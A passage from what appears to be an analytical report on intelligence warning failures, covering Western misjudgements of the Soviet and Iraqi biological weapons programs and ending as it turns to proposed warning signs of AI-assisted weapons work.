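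In the Israeli cases, the CIA's September 1973 report named Syrian divisions and their positions, and Jericho Wall described a specific border attack, yet neither was enough to change the official view. This agrees with Dahl's claim that receptive leaders are necessary, but it supports Betts over Dahl on how hard such leaders are to get.

Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that scholars talk past each other because they label every case a success or a failure. She grades three parts of warning separately, on a five-step scale from full success to complete failure: whether analysts understood the threat in time, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether those people took it seriously. She counts the American warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a success, even though they didn't prevent it, because the analysis was accurate and the US government accepted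 it. France and Germany remained unconvinced, partly because they remembered the flawed American intelligence on Iraq's weapons.

Her scale helps show where a warning failed. If analysts understood a threat and leaders ignored it, a longer list of indicators would not fix the problem. But the grades depend on judgement, and all three of her detailed cases (Covid-19 in Britain, Russian interference in the 2016 American election and the annexation of Crimea) concern threats that materialised. The scale has not yet been tested on a well-argued warning of something that never happened.

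### How far to trust the inquiries

Inquiries share that limitation. In the invented example of cancelled leave, an inquiry would find that leave had been cancelled before 8 of the 10 attacks and might reasonably ask why nobody had acted. It would have no reason to look at the 198 months when leave was cancelled and no attack followed, but nobody can calculate the sign's diagnostic value without them. Real inquiries mention earlier exercises and alerts mostly to explain why people were complacent, and they seldom count how often the same signs appeared without an attack.

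Investigators also know what happened, which can make it seem more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those he told of a particular outcome rated it as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The American post-mortem of 1973 acknowledged that what seemed clear afterwards could not have seemed so clear before. Hindsight sets in quickly. Only three years after the Cuban missile crisis, Wohlstetter (1965), in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, found it almost as hard to recall the mood before the crisis as the weeks before Pearl Harbor.

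A correct warning can also look like a false alarm if the enemy then calls off the attack. Accounts of the chief of staff's lost credibility count the May 1973 warning as a false alarm, but Penney writes that negotiations had seemingly averted an Egyptian attack that month. If so, a correct warning made Israeli and American officials less alert.

An inquiry's findings depend partly on whom it is allowed to examine. The first Pearl Harbor inquiry put most of the blame on the commanders in Hawaii. Later army and navy boards, which had access to secret material, also criticised the heads of both services in Washington. The government initially kept those boards' reports classified. Israel's published findings on the 2023 attack come largely from the army's and Shin Bet's investigations of themselves, so they are better evidence of how officers read the signs than of what ministers did with warnings.

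These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. Documents can show that two offices did not share a file, regardless of what happened later. Hindsight is much more likely to distort a judgment about whether analysts should have drawn the right conclusion from the file.

### A threat with no attack date

A hidden weapons program gives analysts more time than an invasion does, since a warning that comes a year late may still come before anyone uses the weapon. But the lack of a deadline makes it easier to put off a decision. Blum and Paté-Cornell model an analyst who must choose between warning now and waiting to learn more in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*. Waiting soon becomes dangerous when an army is at the border, but waiting for one more report on a suspicious laboratory can seem sensible for years.

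An invasion also shows which assessment was right. The attack on the afternoon of 6 October 1973 disproved the conception, and the inquiry started within weeks. A government that wrongly believes a rival has no biological weapons may never find out, and will then have no failure to investigate. A mistaken suspicion can last just as long, because no date passes that would disprove it. The lesson about earlier false alarms therefore applies only in part, since a mistaken warning of a secret program may never be recognized as mistaken.

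The danger of settling on an innocent explanation applies fully to AI-enabled bioweapons programs, and is probably greater there. Egypt could pass off its army's movements as an exercise for only a few weeks, but a laboratory can claim to be working on vaccines indefinitely. The signs are also likely to be more scattered than in 2001, when the main gap was between two agencies of one government. A technology company may have the AI conversations, a supplier the orders, and a foreign intelligence service the only human source.

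Dahl's remedy needs adapting for bioweapons programs, which may have no date or target to discover. The nearest equivalent of tactical intelligence is probably an insider or a document that identifies a particular site and what people do there. Such evidence is rare. A list of general signs cannot replace it but may help a government decide where to look.

Wohlstetter concluded that governments have to accept uncertainty and make plans that work without a clear warning. The Agranat Commission similarly found that the chief of staff should have called up some reserves early in the week before the war and many more on 5 October, even though Egypt's intentions were unclear. For biological threats, disease surveillance and vaccine stocks do not depend on a clear warning, because they are useful whoever is responsible for an outbreak. But no government can stockpile a vaccine against a pathogen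 that nobody has foreseen, and defensive research can alarm other countries much as a mobilisation does.

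## Why did the West misjudge the Soviet biological weapons program?

The Soviet Union worked on biological weapons from 1928 until its collapse in 1991, and Western governments misjudged the effort for most of that time. The case is the best available test of whether indicators can reveal a hidden biological program, because analysts looked for signs for decades and former insiders later described much of what they had missed.

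The program grew greatly after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The Ministry of Defence kept its older laboratories, and in 1973 and 1974 the leadership added Biopreparat, whose institutes and factories produced real medicines and vaccines as cover for weapons work. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), counts 40 to 50 facilities with about 65,000 staff, including roughly 30,000 at Biopreparat. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's 900-page history of the program, published in 2012, also gives a total of 65,000, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly. A British estimate from 1999 puts Biopreparat alone at 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff, with another 15,000 at the ministry. Slides about the 2012 book from CISSM, a security research centre at the University of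 Maryland, list about 45 Biopreparat facilities. The counts differ partly because it is hard to say who belonged to the program. Some sites were workshops or cover operations, and at one institute with 4,200 staff, only 30 people had clearance for offensive work.

### The island that did not match

*The Probability of Soviet Employment of BW and CW in the Event of Attacks upon the US*, an American estimate for 1951 to 1954, called it "highly probable" that the Soviet Union had an extensive program. By 1965, American analysts had lost that confidence. That year, Lexow and Hoptman wrote in *The Enigma of Soviet BW*, an article for the CIA's in-house journal, that there was no firm evidence of any offensive program.

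Much of their article concerns Vozrozhdeniye, a remote island in the Aral Sea. Hirsch, a former German intelligence officer, reported in 1951 that the Soviet army had tested biological weapons there before the Second World War. Analysts then studied the region's fishing, transport, geology and weather in detail, but they learned almost nothing about the island itself until 1957, when aerial photographs showed more than 150 buildings, barracks for about 1,400 people, a walled compound, and tracks leading to five sites that each had a tower.

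The analysts worried that years of suspicion had biased the people reading the photographs, so they considered other explanations, including a missile base, a fish-processing plant, a prison and a school for secret police. They rejected them all. They were sure only that the place was military, and they would not classify it as a biological test site for three reasons. The grids for measuring how a test cloud spreads looked small and ill-defined compared with those at the Soviet chemical proving ground and at American test sites. There was no sophisticated airstrip. And people appeared to live on a smaller island directly downwind, which the analysts thought ruled out tests with live agents.

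They were wrong about the island. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that it reopened in the 1950s as the Soviet Union's only open-air site for realistic tests of biological weapons. Smithson attributes a 1971 smallpox outbreak in the port of Aralsk to an outdoor test there. The downwind objection was the weakest of the three, because it assumed that Soviet officers would take as much care as American ones. This is an example of mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary reasons and organises as one's own side does. Mirror-imaging had also led analysts to their original, correct suspicion, since they had expected a Soviet program largely because the United States had a big one and the Soviet Union knew about it.

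Lexow and Hoptman also argued that an advanced Soviet program "should have surfaced" by then, as the nuclear and chemical programs had. But they also complained of tight Soviet security and censorship, so the failure to detect such a program was weak evidence that it didn't exist. The same was true of the well-hidden wartime command in the invented military example. Still, they sensibly concluded that their information depended too much on experience and "sensitivity to indicators", and that the United States needed more spies.

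### The 1969 estimate and the empty desks

In February 1969 American intelligence agencies prepared a new estimate of Soviet chemical and biological warfare. It was a routine update that replaced papers from 1963 and 1964, according to the CIA's *Secretariat Summary of USIB Agenda for 13 February* (1969). According to Smithson's summary of the estimate, the agencies credited the Soviet Union with an active research program and some ability to retaliate in kind. But they thought Soviet generals were sceptical of weapons that worked slowly and unpredictably and to which their own population was vulnerable. They also thought political considerations would weigh heavily against using such weapons first. The analysis informed President Richard Nixon's decision that November to give up American biological weapons.

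Smithson calls the estimate "far off the mark", because Soviet war plans came to include biological attacks on American and NATO targets. Zilinskas's history makes the estimate seem more reasonable for its time. He finds that the Soviet program had stalled in the late 1960s, when most of the defence ministry's top officials had come to believe that nuclear weapons far surpassed biological ones. Igor Domaradski, a Biopreparat scientist, claimed that the high command had considered closing the program. But the army already had several finished biological weapons, and a secret 1967 decree had called for Soviet preparations to match the American program. The agencies may have been roughly right about the generals' view of biological weapons while underestimating the arsenal the army already had.

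The 1969 estimate was out of date within about three years. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a politically well-connected biochemist, helped persuade the leadership that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. CISSM's slides describe the scientists' motive as parochial: they wanted money for molecular genetics, a field that Soviet biology had suppressed for decades. An analyst who considered only the Soviet army's needs would have had trouble predicting a program that scientists had promoted partly to fund their own research.

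Few analysts were left to notice the change. After Nixon's decision and the signing of the Convention, Western specialists in biological weapons retired or moved to other work, and governments cut budgets and closed intelligence desks. As late as 1979, a senior British policy official described the biological threat as nebulous. Nixon's announcement had also left the impression that biological weapons were uncontrollable and that the American ones had not worked, although they had worked.

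A British specialist later coined the term "nuclear blindness" for the attitude behind this neglect. Western governments focused so much on explosive power that they saw no reason for a country with nuclear missiles to want biological weapons as well. This view was plausible, because many Soviet officers had shared it in the 1960s, but no one was checking whether it still held.

Soviet officials also misread the United States, because they did not believe it would really abandon biological weapons. The United States had encouraged this disbelief by running a covert operation that falsely implied it had a secret program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, call the operation "a horrendous mistake." It is uncertain how much the operation mattered, because none of the available Politburo documents mention it, according to CISSM's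 slides.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals that was closed to foreigners, and killed at least 68 people. The bacteria had escaped from Compound 19, a military site, after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the American documents on the case, which show how slowly the news travelled.

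The first public report came that October, in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. A CIA report of 15 October mentioned a weapons accident as one possible explanation for the rumours but found the evidence insufficient. When the newspaper printed more details in early 1980, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from the previous spring. These showed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the defence minister. The United States had collected signs of the accident during the outbreak, but nobody recognised them until a newspaper gave analysts a place and a date.

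In March 1980 an interagency committee concluded that an accident at the military site had caused the outbreak, according to the State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. Soviet officials usually announced natural epidemics, so the committee thought their silence was telling. Its sources agreed on the time and place, and their technical details were accurate. The committee considered other causes, including a mishap in testing or making vaccine, and decided that none explained the events. It judged that there was a "high probability" of a continuing weapons program at the site.

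The State Department dissented from that last step. It accepted that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing weapons. This was reasonable, since analysts could not infer from one leak how large the program was or what the site was making a year later. The Defense Intelligence Agency was less cautious, and on 25 March it described strong circumstantial evidence of an illegal store of agents and of likely weapons development or production. Smithson writes that the agency's March assessment relied on four Soviet informants, above all a physician who had spoken to doctors treating the victims. Those doctors had seen symptoms that did not fit infection from eating infected meat or through a cut.

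Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on infected meat. This was somewhat plausible, because anthrax occurred naturally in the area and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review its evidence. He was unconvinced, because most of the medical information was second-hand and an American professor living in the city at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present their case in the United States in 1988, called it "completely plausible", and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it.

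American analysts were also partly wrong. The deaths had continued for nearly two months, and the analysts assumed that inhaled anthrax always killed quickly, so they blamed the later deaths on meat from cattle that the leak had contaminated. Meselson pointed out that nobody had found evidence of intestinal anthrax, the form caused by infected meat, and he took this as a reason to doubt the agencies' sources. Inhaled anthrax can take weeks to appear, as research from the 1950s had already indicated, but both sides had overlooked that work.

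*Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), a Defense Intelligence Agency booklet, listed signs that the agency considered inconsistent with an outbreak from bad meat. Soldiers had been among the first casualties, the army had taken complete control within two weeks, and aircraft had sprayed disinfectant on rooftops. The agency saw the spraying as a clear attempt to clean up after an airborne release. It also estimated that the whole Soviet Union would have about 17 intestinal cases and 8 inhalation cases in a normal year, far fewer than were reported from Sverdlovsk. That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single batch of infected meat can also cause many cases at once.

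Meselson changed his mind after Russia let him lead a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site, that livestock had died further along the same line, and that the strip matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. This pattern separated the two explanations more clearly than any other sign, but outsiders could not have used it in 1980 because it required knowing who the victims were and where they had been.

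Even then, experts disagreed about the purpose of the work. Meselson estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that might have come from permitted defensive research. American weapons specialists estimated that pounds had escaped, which would be hard to explain as defensive research. By 1994 other evidence had shown that the Soviet program was offensive, but the outbreak alone might never have shown this.

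### Yellow rain and a loss of credibility

During the argument over Sverdlovsk, the United States made a second accusation. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia had described attacks with a yellow substance, soon known as "yellow rain". In February 1982 American agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had supplied fungal toxins to its allies there and that thousands of people had died. Another declassified CIA estimate treated the matter as settled at the highest levels of government and considered what it meant for American security.

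Wampler and Blanton write that investigators, including some who worked with Meselson, eventually found the accusation unsubstantiated. Meselson and others argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings. According to CISSM's slides, the Soviet program never produced toxins of this kind. Both accusations came from the same agencies, so the weakness of this one probably added to Meselson's doubts about the other.

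The Defense Intelligence Agency's 1986 booklet mixed sound and unsound claims. The agency correctly told the public that the Soviet program was offensive, went far beyond what the Convention allowed, and used new biotechnology. It listed Vozrozhdeniye as a "candidate" test site, which was closer to the truth than the 1965 verdict. But it also repeated the yellow rain charge on the opening page, blamed the Sverdlovsk leak on an explosion, and passed on reports of 1,000 or more cases.

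The booklet also shows that the agency noticed the investment that paid for much of the program but took it to be mostly civilian. The agency noted that the Soviet government had made a biotechnology industry a top priority in 1974, when Biopreparat was taking shape. But it treated this industry as mostly legitimate and the weapons work as something the Ministry of Defence did in its own installations. The booklet's section on how the Soviet Union organised biological warfare is about the army's chemical troops and leaves out Biopreparat.

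Other American reports of the 1980s came closer. Smithson writes that they identified at least seven military facilities and the secret council that supervised the work, and that reviews of scientific publications pointed to other ministries and to genetic engineering. Many officials did not believe them. Doug MacEachin, who headed arms control work at the CIA, said that the estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they "went beyond the evidence too many times". But the program turned out to be larger than the Reagan administration had alleged. An estimate can go beyond its evidence and still be too low, so a careful reader may reject it for good reasons and end up further from the truth.

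### Two defectors

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. According to Smithson, Pasechnik's description of the program disproved the view that a nuclear power would forgo biological weapons. He could also name institutes and say what people did in them, so analysts knew where to look.

Britain and the United States protested privately in May 1990. Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy director of Biopreparat, delivered the draft denial to a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew none of it was true. Hoffman (2010), a journalist who obtained internal Kremlin papers, found that top Soviet leaders debated the cover-up while rebuffing the protests. Western experts began visiting some sites in 1991, and in early 1992 Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the program had existed.

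Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, defected that autumn. By then the program's existence was no longer in doubt, and his main contribution was to describe its scale, methods and war plans. An insider's testimony was much better evidence than overhead photographs, but it still needed checking, and parts of his account remain in dispute. He said that the Soviet Union had adapted a large intercontinental missile, the SS-18, to carry biological agents, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that nobody ever finished or tested such a system. The CIA and the Pentagon thought he exaggerated how much the factories could make, although Western visitors to some of them later found astonishing capacity.

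### Did the West fail to detect it?

*Why the United States underestimated the Soviet BW threat* (Jaehnig, 2006) argues that American intelligence repeatedly failed to detect the program's scope and character, despite suspicious outbreaks, credible informants and strange activity in reconnaissance images. *Living Weapons* (Koblentz, 2009) agrees that the agencies had serious problems but calls their intelligence on the Soviet program "better than commonly understood".

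These judgements can be reconciled. Koblentz's view fits the evidence on whether a program existed. American agencies suspected one in the early 1950s, identified the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak within a year, and held throughout the 1980s that the Soviet Union was violating the Convention. Jaehnig's view fits the evidence on what sort of program it was, since the agencies largely missed Biopreparat until Pasechnik described it. That gap was serious because a government might dismiss a small stock kept for retaliation, but not tens of thousands of people preparing for large-scale use.

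The answer also depends on the decade. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call American intelligence thin before 1972, "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s, and somewhat better in the 1980s. It was therefore worst when the Soviet Union was building Biopreparat. But they learned more from interviews with former Soviet scientists than from declassified official records, and they note that an unknown number of American reports remain secret. If those reports are good, they will strengthen Koblentz's case.

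Intelligence on the program was hard to collect, and more effort would only partly have helped. Koblentz blames dual use and the lack of easily detectable signatures. Smithson cites Stepnogorsk, a huge weapons plant in Kazakhstan. Photographs of it showed storage bunkers but little else to distinguish it from an ordinary factory. The signs were much clearer from inside. New recruits noticed heavy security around nearby buildings and thought it odd that they couldn't talk to scientists in the next laboratory. Domaradski remarked that anyone but an infant would have understood what the work was for. But the KGB watched the staff constantly and let only a few of the most trusted travel abroad, so no senior insider defected until 1989.

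AI-assisted programs may be harder to detect through insiders. The Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people, and it still took decades for one well-placed scientist to reach the West. If AI allows a much smaller staff to do comparable work, there will be fewer people who might defect or talk.

Other parts of the failure had little to do with collection. Smithson concludes that Western agencies both "missed and discounted" valid indicators, and the discounting was easier to avoid. Analysts in 1965 had good photographs of a real test site. In the 1980s, the agencies had a largely correct account of Sverdlovsk but weakened it by presenting guesses and the yellow rain charge with similar confidence. Separating what analysts had seen from what they inferred more clearly might have helped in both cases.

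After 1989 Western governments had warning of the program, and the main problem was what to do about it. Smithson faults Britain and the United States for not applying enough political or economic pressure to close it, even after their experts had seen incriminating equipment. CISSM's slides suggest that Western leaders held back because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was losing control of his country, and they had other arms agreements to protect and did not want to weaken him further. They later treated Yeltsin with the same caution, having decided that pressing the matter carried too much political risk. Russia never opened the Ministry of Defence's main biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, and by the mid-1990s the visits had stopped.

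## What went wrong when indicators were applied to Iraq?

Western intelligence agencies assessed Iraq's biological weapons twice, from much the same kinds of evidence, and made opposite mistakes. In 1991 they underestimated a working program. In 2002 they reported that the program was larger than before, although it had ended years earlier. Unlike the Soviet case, Iraq also shows what the signs look like when there is no program.

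The Iraqi program was far smaller than the Soviet one. Smithson estimates that about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians worked on it, under a handful of officials close to Saddam Hussein.

### The target list of 1991

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, a US-led coalition prepared to drive it out, and planners wanted to destroy any biological weapons from the air. They had little intelligence, and an expert quoted by Smithson described it as "based more on probabilities than evidence". Analysts therefore identified possible sites partly by visible features. These included heavy security, such as multiple fences, guard towers and air-defence batteries, and substantial equipment for handling air and processing materials.

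UN inspectors later learned what many of these sites had been doing, so the bombing works as a rough test of the list. Smithson gives these results:

| Result | Site | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified | Salman Pak, Al Taji | The coalition bombed both |
| Identified for another reason | Al Muthanna | The coalition bombed it as a chemical weapons plant, unaware of its biological work |
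| Missed | Al Hakam | The main production site came through unharmed |
| Known but spared | Al Daura | Analysts knew of this civilian vaccine plant, but it lacked visible heavy security |
| Wrongly listed | Al Kindi, Al Latifiyah | Analysts took both for production sites |
| Wrongly bombed | Baby milk plant at Abu Ghraib | The coalition destroyed it, though it had no part in the program |
| Storage | 19 bunkers | Bombs hit them, but the filled weapons were elsewhere |

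Analysts had recognised the biological role of only two of the five program sites in the table. Bombing is an imperfect measure of what they knew, since planners may spare a civilian plant for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Still, the two sites that escaped bombing each had only one of the two signs, heavy security and high containment. Al Hakam stood alone in the desert behind heavy security, with a layout like Al Muthanna's. But Iraq made its agents and filled its weapons in buildings without containment barriers, which inspectors used to modern safety standards could hardly believe. Al Daura had the country's only high-containment production plant but no conspicuous guard. An analyst who required both signs would have passed over both sites.

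Expecting good containment was another case of mirror-imaging. The security indicator failed for a different reason. Al Hakam had the expected security, but analysts still missed the site. Iraq was a police state that had recently fought an eight-year war with Iran, and guarded compounds were probably too common there for Al Hakam to stand out.

The false alarms arose because fences and air handling do not show what a building is used to make. Al Kindi, for example, was a veterinary vaccine plant. Iraq had moved some of its equipment to Al Hakam, so analysts who suspected Al Kindi were nearly right about the machinery but wrong about where Iraq was using it. Iraq had put its biological weapons in places that included air bases and a railway tunnel, though the bunkers were a reasonable guess at where an army would keep them.

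The agencies correctly judged before the war that Iraq was developing biological weapons, and they named two of its main agents, anthrax and botulinum toxin. But they greatly underestimated how much Iraq had produced. According to the *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, a presidential panel that reported in 2005, they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of agent. Iraq later admitted to making 30,165 litres.

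### From "could have" to "has"

Iraq secretly destroyed its biological weapons after the war, and by 1995 UN inspectors had forced it to admit to the program. The inspectors oversaw the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996 and left the country in December 1998. The WMD Commission traced how American estimates grew steadily more alarming after that.

In 1997 the agencies expected Iraq to wait until sanctions ended or inspections weakened before making more agent. After the inspectors left, the agencies had no reliable intelligence that production had resumed, but in 1999 they judged that Iraq was "probably continuing work". In December 2000 a special report mentioned credible information from a single source but noted that the agencies could not confirm it. By October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts were writing that Iraq continued to produce at least three agents. In October 2002 the agencies'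 joint estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons, and that most parts of the program were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war.

Nearly all the new information behind these changes came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany and whom the Americans codenamed Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him describing vehicle-mounted factories for biological agents. German intelligence questioned him but would not let the Americans do so. The American collectors who passed on his reports saw themselves as a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether to believe him, but the analysts could judge only whether his story was plausible.

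There were warnings about Curveball, the German intelligence source who claimed that Iraq had mobile bioweapons factories. An American officer who met him once, in May 2000, noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the factories took. Analysts discounted the wall, speculating that Iraq might have put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites.

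They trusted him largely because so many of his details were accurate. In a heated meeting in December 2002, a CIA officer objected that the matching details showed only that he had been to the place he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. She had the better argument, because a liar who has worked in a building can describe it as well as an honest witness can, so an accurate description is weak evidence of what went on inside.

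The October 2002 estimate attributed the mobile factories to several sources, but those other than Curveball had supplied only one report each. The CIA had already judged one of them a fabricator, but his report stayed in use because nobody had recalled it. Another retracted his story in 2003. The apparent agreement among sources was close to what Grabo called false confirmation, and it misled people inside the CIA as well. In the autumn of 2002, a CIA division chief heard that the Germans themselves doubted Curveball, but he thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed the case also rested on other evidence.

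Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented the claim about mobile factories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq. The commission found no evidence that anyone had told him of the doubts. Koblentz writes that every American allegation about Iraqi biological weapons activity turned out to be wrong.

### What the searchers found

After the invasion, the US government sent a team called the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. The group worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to Duelfer's *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD*. Its key findings, which begin with the chapter *Regime Strategic Intent*, state that Iraq appears to have destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. The group judged that Iraq gave up the remaining program in late 1995 because discovery would have hurt its chances of getting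 UN sanctions lifted. It found no direct evidence of plans for a new program after 1996, and no sign of presidential-level interest in biological weapons from the mid-1990s.

In the spring of 2003, troops found two trailers that seemed to match Curveball's account. The CIA called them probable mobile factories, and Curveball said he recognised components in photographs. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. The analysts who first misjudged them had the actual equipment rather than a satellite image, so dual-use equipment can mislead analysts even when they can examine it directly.

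The group also reviewed a set of pre-war indicators for chemical weapons, based on suspicious movements and storage at 11 major depots. It found plausible innocent explanations for the activity. It found no chemical weapons work at the depot that analysts had linked most strongly to chemical weapons.

The group could not document that Iraq had destroyed everything, and one official had kept some seed stocks, the starter cultures for growing agents, until 2003. Many of its witnesses were prisoners who had reason to play down what they had done because they feared prosecution. But the group could visit sites, read captured papers and question the people in charge, so its failure to find a program is much stronger evidence that none existed than a failure to see one from outside.

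### Two inquiries into the reasoning

The American commission chaired by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman told President George W. Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, hidden programs before and obstructed inspectors, so the commission did not blame the agencies for suspecting that he still had such weapons. It objected that this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption". Analysts accepted poor evidence that Iraq had the weapons and began to require proof that it did not.

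The clearest example from Iraq of reasoning from a dual-use purchase is nuclear. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies concluded that it wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. They focused on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. If they had applied Heuer and Pherson's test, they would have asked how likely the purchase was under each explanation, and rockets explained it at least as well as centrifuges did.

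The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler review after its chairman, found a similar pattern in Britain. When the evidence on chemical and biological weapons was ambiguous, the government's Joint Intelligence Committee tended to infer that banned programs existed. The review rated British work on Iraq's nuclear capabilities much more highly, noting that analysts had considered alternative explanations and admitted earlier mistakes.

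British intelligence also had few good sources. It relied on five main human sources, two of whom supplied most of the influential reports. After the war, it still considered two of the five reliable, and their reports had been less worrying than those from the other three. In September 2002, a report from a new source seemed to confirm that Iraq was making chemical and biological agents. Officials kept the report from the government's own technical experts to protect the source, and withdrew it as unreliable in July 2003.

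The review's account of plague shows how an old suspicion can persist with little new evidence. Reports from around 1990 had suggested that Iraq was working on plague as a weapon. Little new information followed, and the UN inspectors' final report in 1999 did not mention it. Yet in 2002 British assessments listed plague as "possibly" available to Iraq, and defence intelligence judged it "probably" available. Officials explained that nothing had categorically ruled out the original reports. The Committee of Privy Counsellors noted that nobody had found evidence of Iraqi plague since the war, but Smithson writes that Iraq once produced the bacteria and apparently could not work out how to spread them. If she is right, the old reports had some basis, but they were still not evidence of what Iraq possessed in 2002.

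The committee thought the government had been right to take precautions against plague in 1990 and 1991, despite the doubtful reports. Assuming the worst makes sense when deciding whether to protect troops, but it is a poor basis for telling the public what weapons another country has. By 2002 the British government was using the same intelligence for both purposes.

### Overcorrecting for 1991

The first mistake helped cause the second. Besides underestimating Iraq's stock of biological agents, American agencies had judged in November 1990 that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they discovered a far more advanced program than expected. The WMD Commission describes analysts as "burned" by the experience. The analysts had correctly learned that Iraq hid things well and that they themselves tended to see too little.

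Analysts reasonably started from a higher base rate for a country that had already run a secret program, but they also stopped treating a lack of evidence as a reason to doubt that a program still existed. A CIA memorandum for a senior policymaker argued that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors showed that the mobile factories were well hidden. The commission observed that analysts seem never to have considered that the factories might not exist.

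The memorandum is wrong because an empty search cannot be evidence that the factories exist, although skilled concealment can make it nearly worthless as evidence that they don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts think the factories are as likely to exist as not, and that a search would find them half the time if they were there. After one empty search, the chance that they exist falls from 50 percent to 33 percent, and after a second, independent one, it falls to 20 percent. If Iraq hides things so well that a search would succeed only one time in ten, one empty search still lowers the chance from 50 percent to about 47 percent.

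Better reasoning might not have led the intelligence agencies to the right answer on Iraq. *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a Hudson Institute review of Jervis's *Why Intelligence Fails* (2011), describes his argument that the agencies' reading of Saddam Hussein was "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives". Jervis doubts that they would have revised it much even if policymakers had asked hard questions. On this view, the agencies' real failure was presenting the estimate with such certainty.

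The commission is less forgiving and holds that the agencies should have come much closer to the truth. The two views differ less if Curveball is removed from the biological estimate. A CIA official involved in the dispute said that removing him would have left one other human source and "not much more". Analysts would then have been back roughly where they were in 1999, when they suspected that Iraq was probably continuing some work but admitted that they couldn't confirm any production. That estimate would still have been wrong, as Jervis would expect, but ministers would have known that they were acting on a suspicion.

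### The same signs with and without a program

Most of the signs that suggested Iraq had a biological weapons program in 2002 had also been present in 1990, when it did have one. Iraq had scientists who knew how to make biological weapons, and civilian plants with equipment that could make them. It bought goods through front companies and hid who would use them. Its officials lied to inspectors. The Iraq Survey Group found all of these signs but did not find a program.

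Some of the indicators had come to have innocent or less sinister explanations. Sanctions gave Iraq reason to smuggle conventional arms and many other goods, so secret purchasing no longer pointed specifically to biological weapons. Iraq's scientists still had the knowledge they had gained in the weapons program, even though it had closed. Saddam Hussein also had his own reasons for staying ambiguous about what weapons he had.

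Indicators that are equally common with and without a weapons program do not change the odds that one exists, however many are found. Indicators that are only slightly more common with a program add little, even together. Five independent indicators that are each 1.2 times as common when a program exists would multiply the odds by only about 2.5, yet a checklist with all five ticked would look damning.

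Dual-use purchases can be informative when the quantity exceeds civilian needs. In 1995, inspectors confronted Iraq about past imports of nutrients for growing bacteria, in quantities for which its small biotechnology industry had no civilian use. To recognise the excess, the inspectors had to know how much the country's hospitals and factories normally needed. Analysts lost this kind of knowledge when inspections ended. The Butler review concluded that the UN inspectors had been more effective than governments realised at the time.

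AI is likely to make it more tempting to conclude that a state or group has a biological weapons program merely because it could have one. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq could have set up an elementary program within weeks or months of deciding to, but found no indication that it was doing so. If AI gives more states and groups that kind of ability, more of them will look the way Iraq did in 2002, including many with no interest in weapons.

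## Which warning signs of AI-assisted weapons work have been proposed in public?

Intelligence agencies keep their current indicator lists secret, so most public proposals come from former officials, scientific committees, think tanks and AI companies. One of the most explicit is *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026), by a physician who led biosecurity policy in Joe Biden's White House. Panjabi names three developments to watch for and argues that officials should agree in advance how to respond to each.

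### A trigger agreed beforehand

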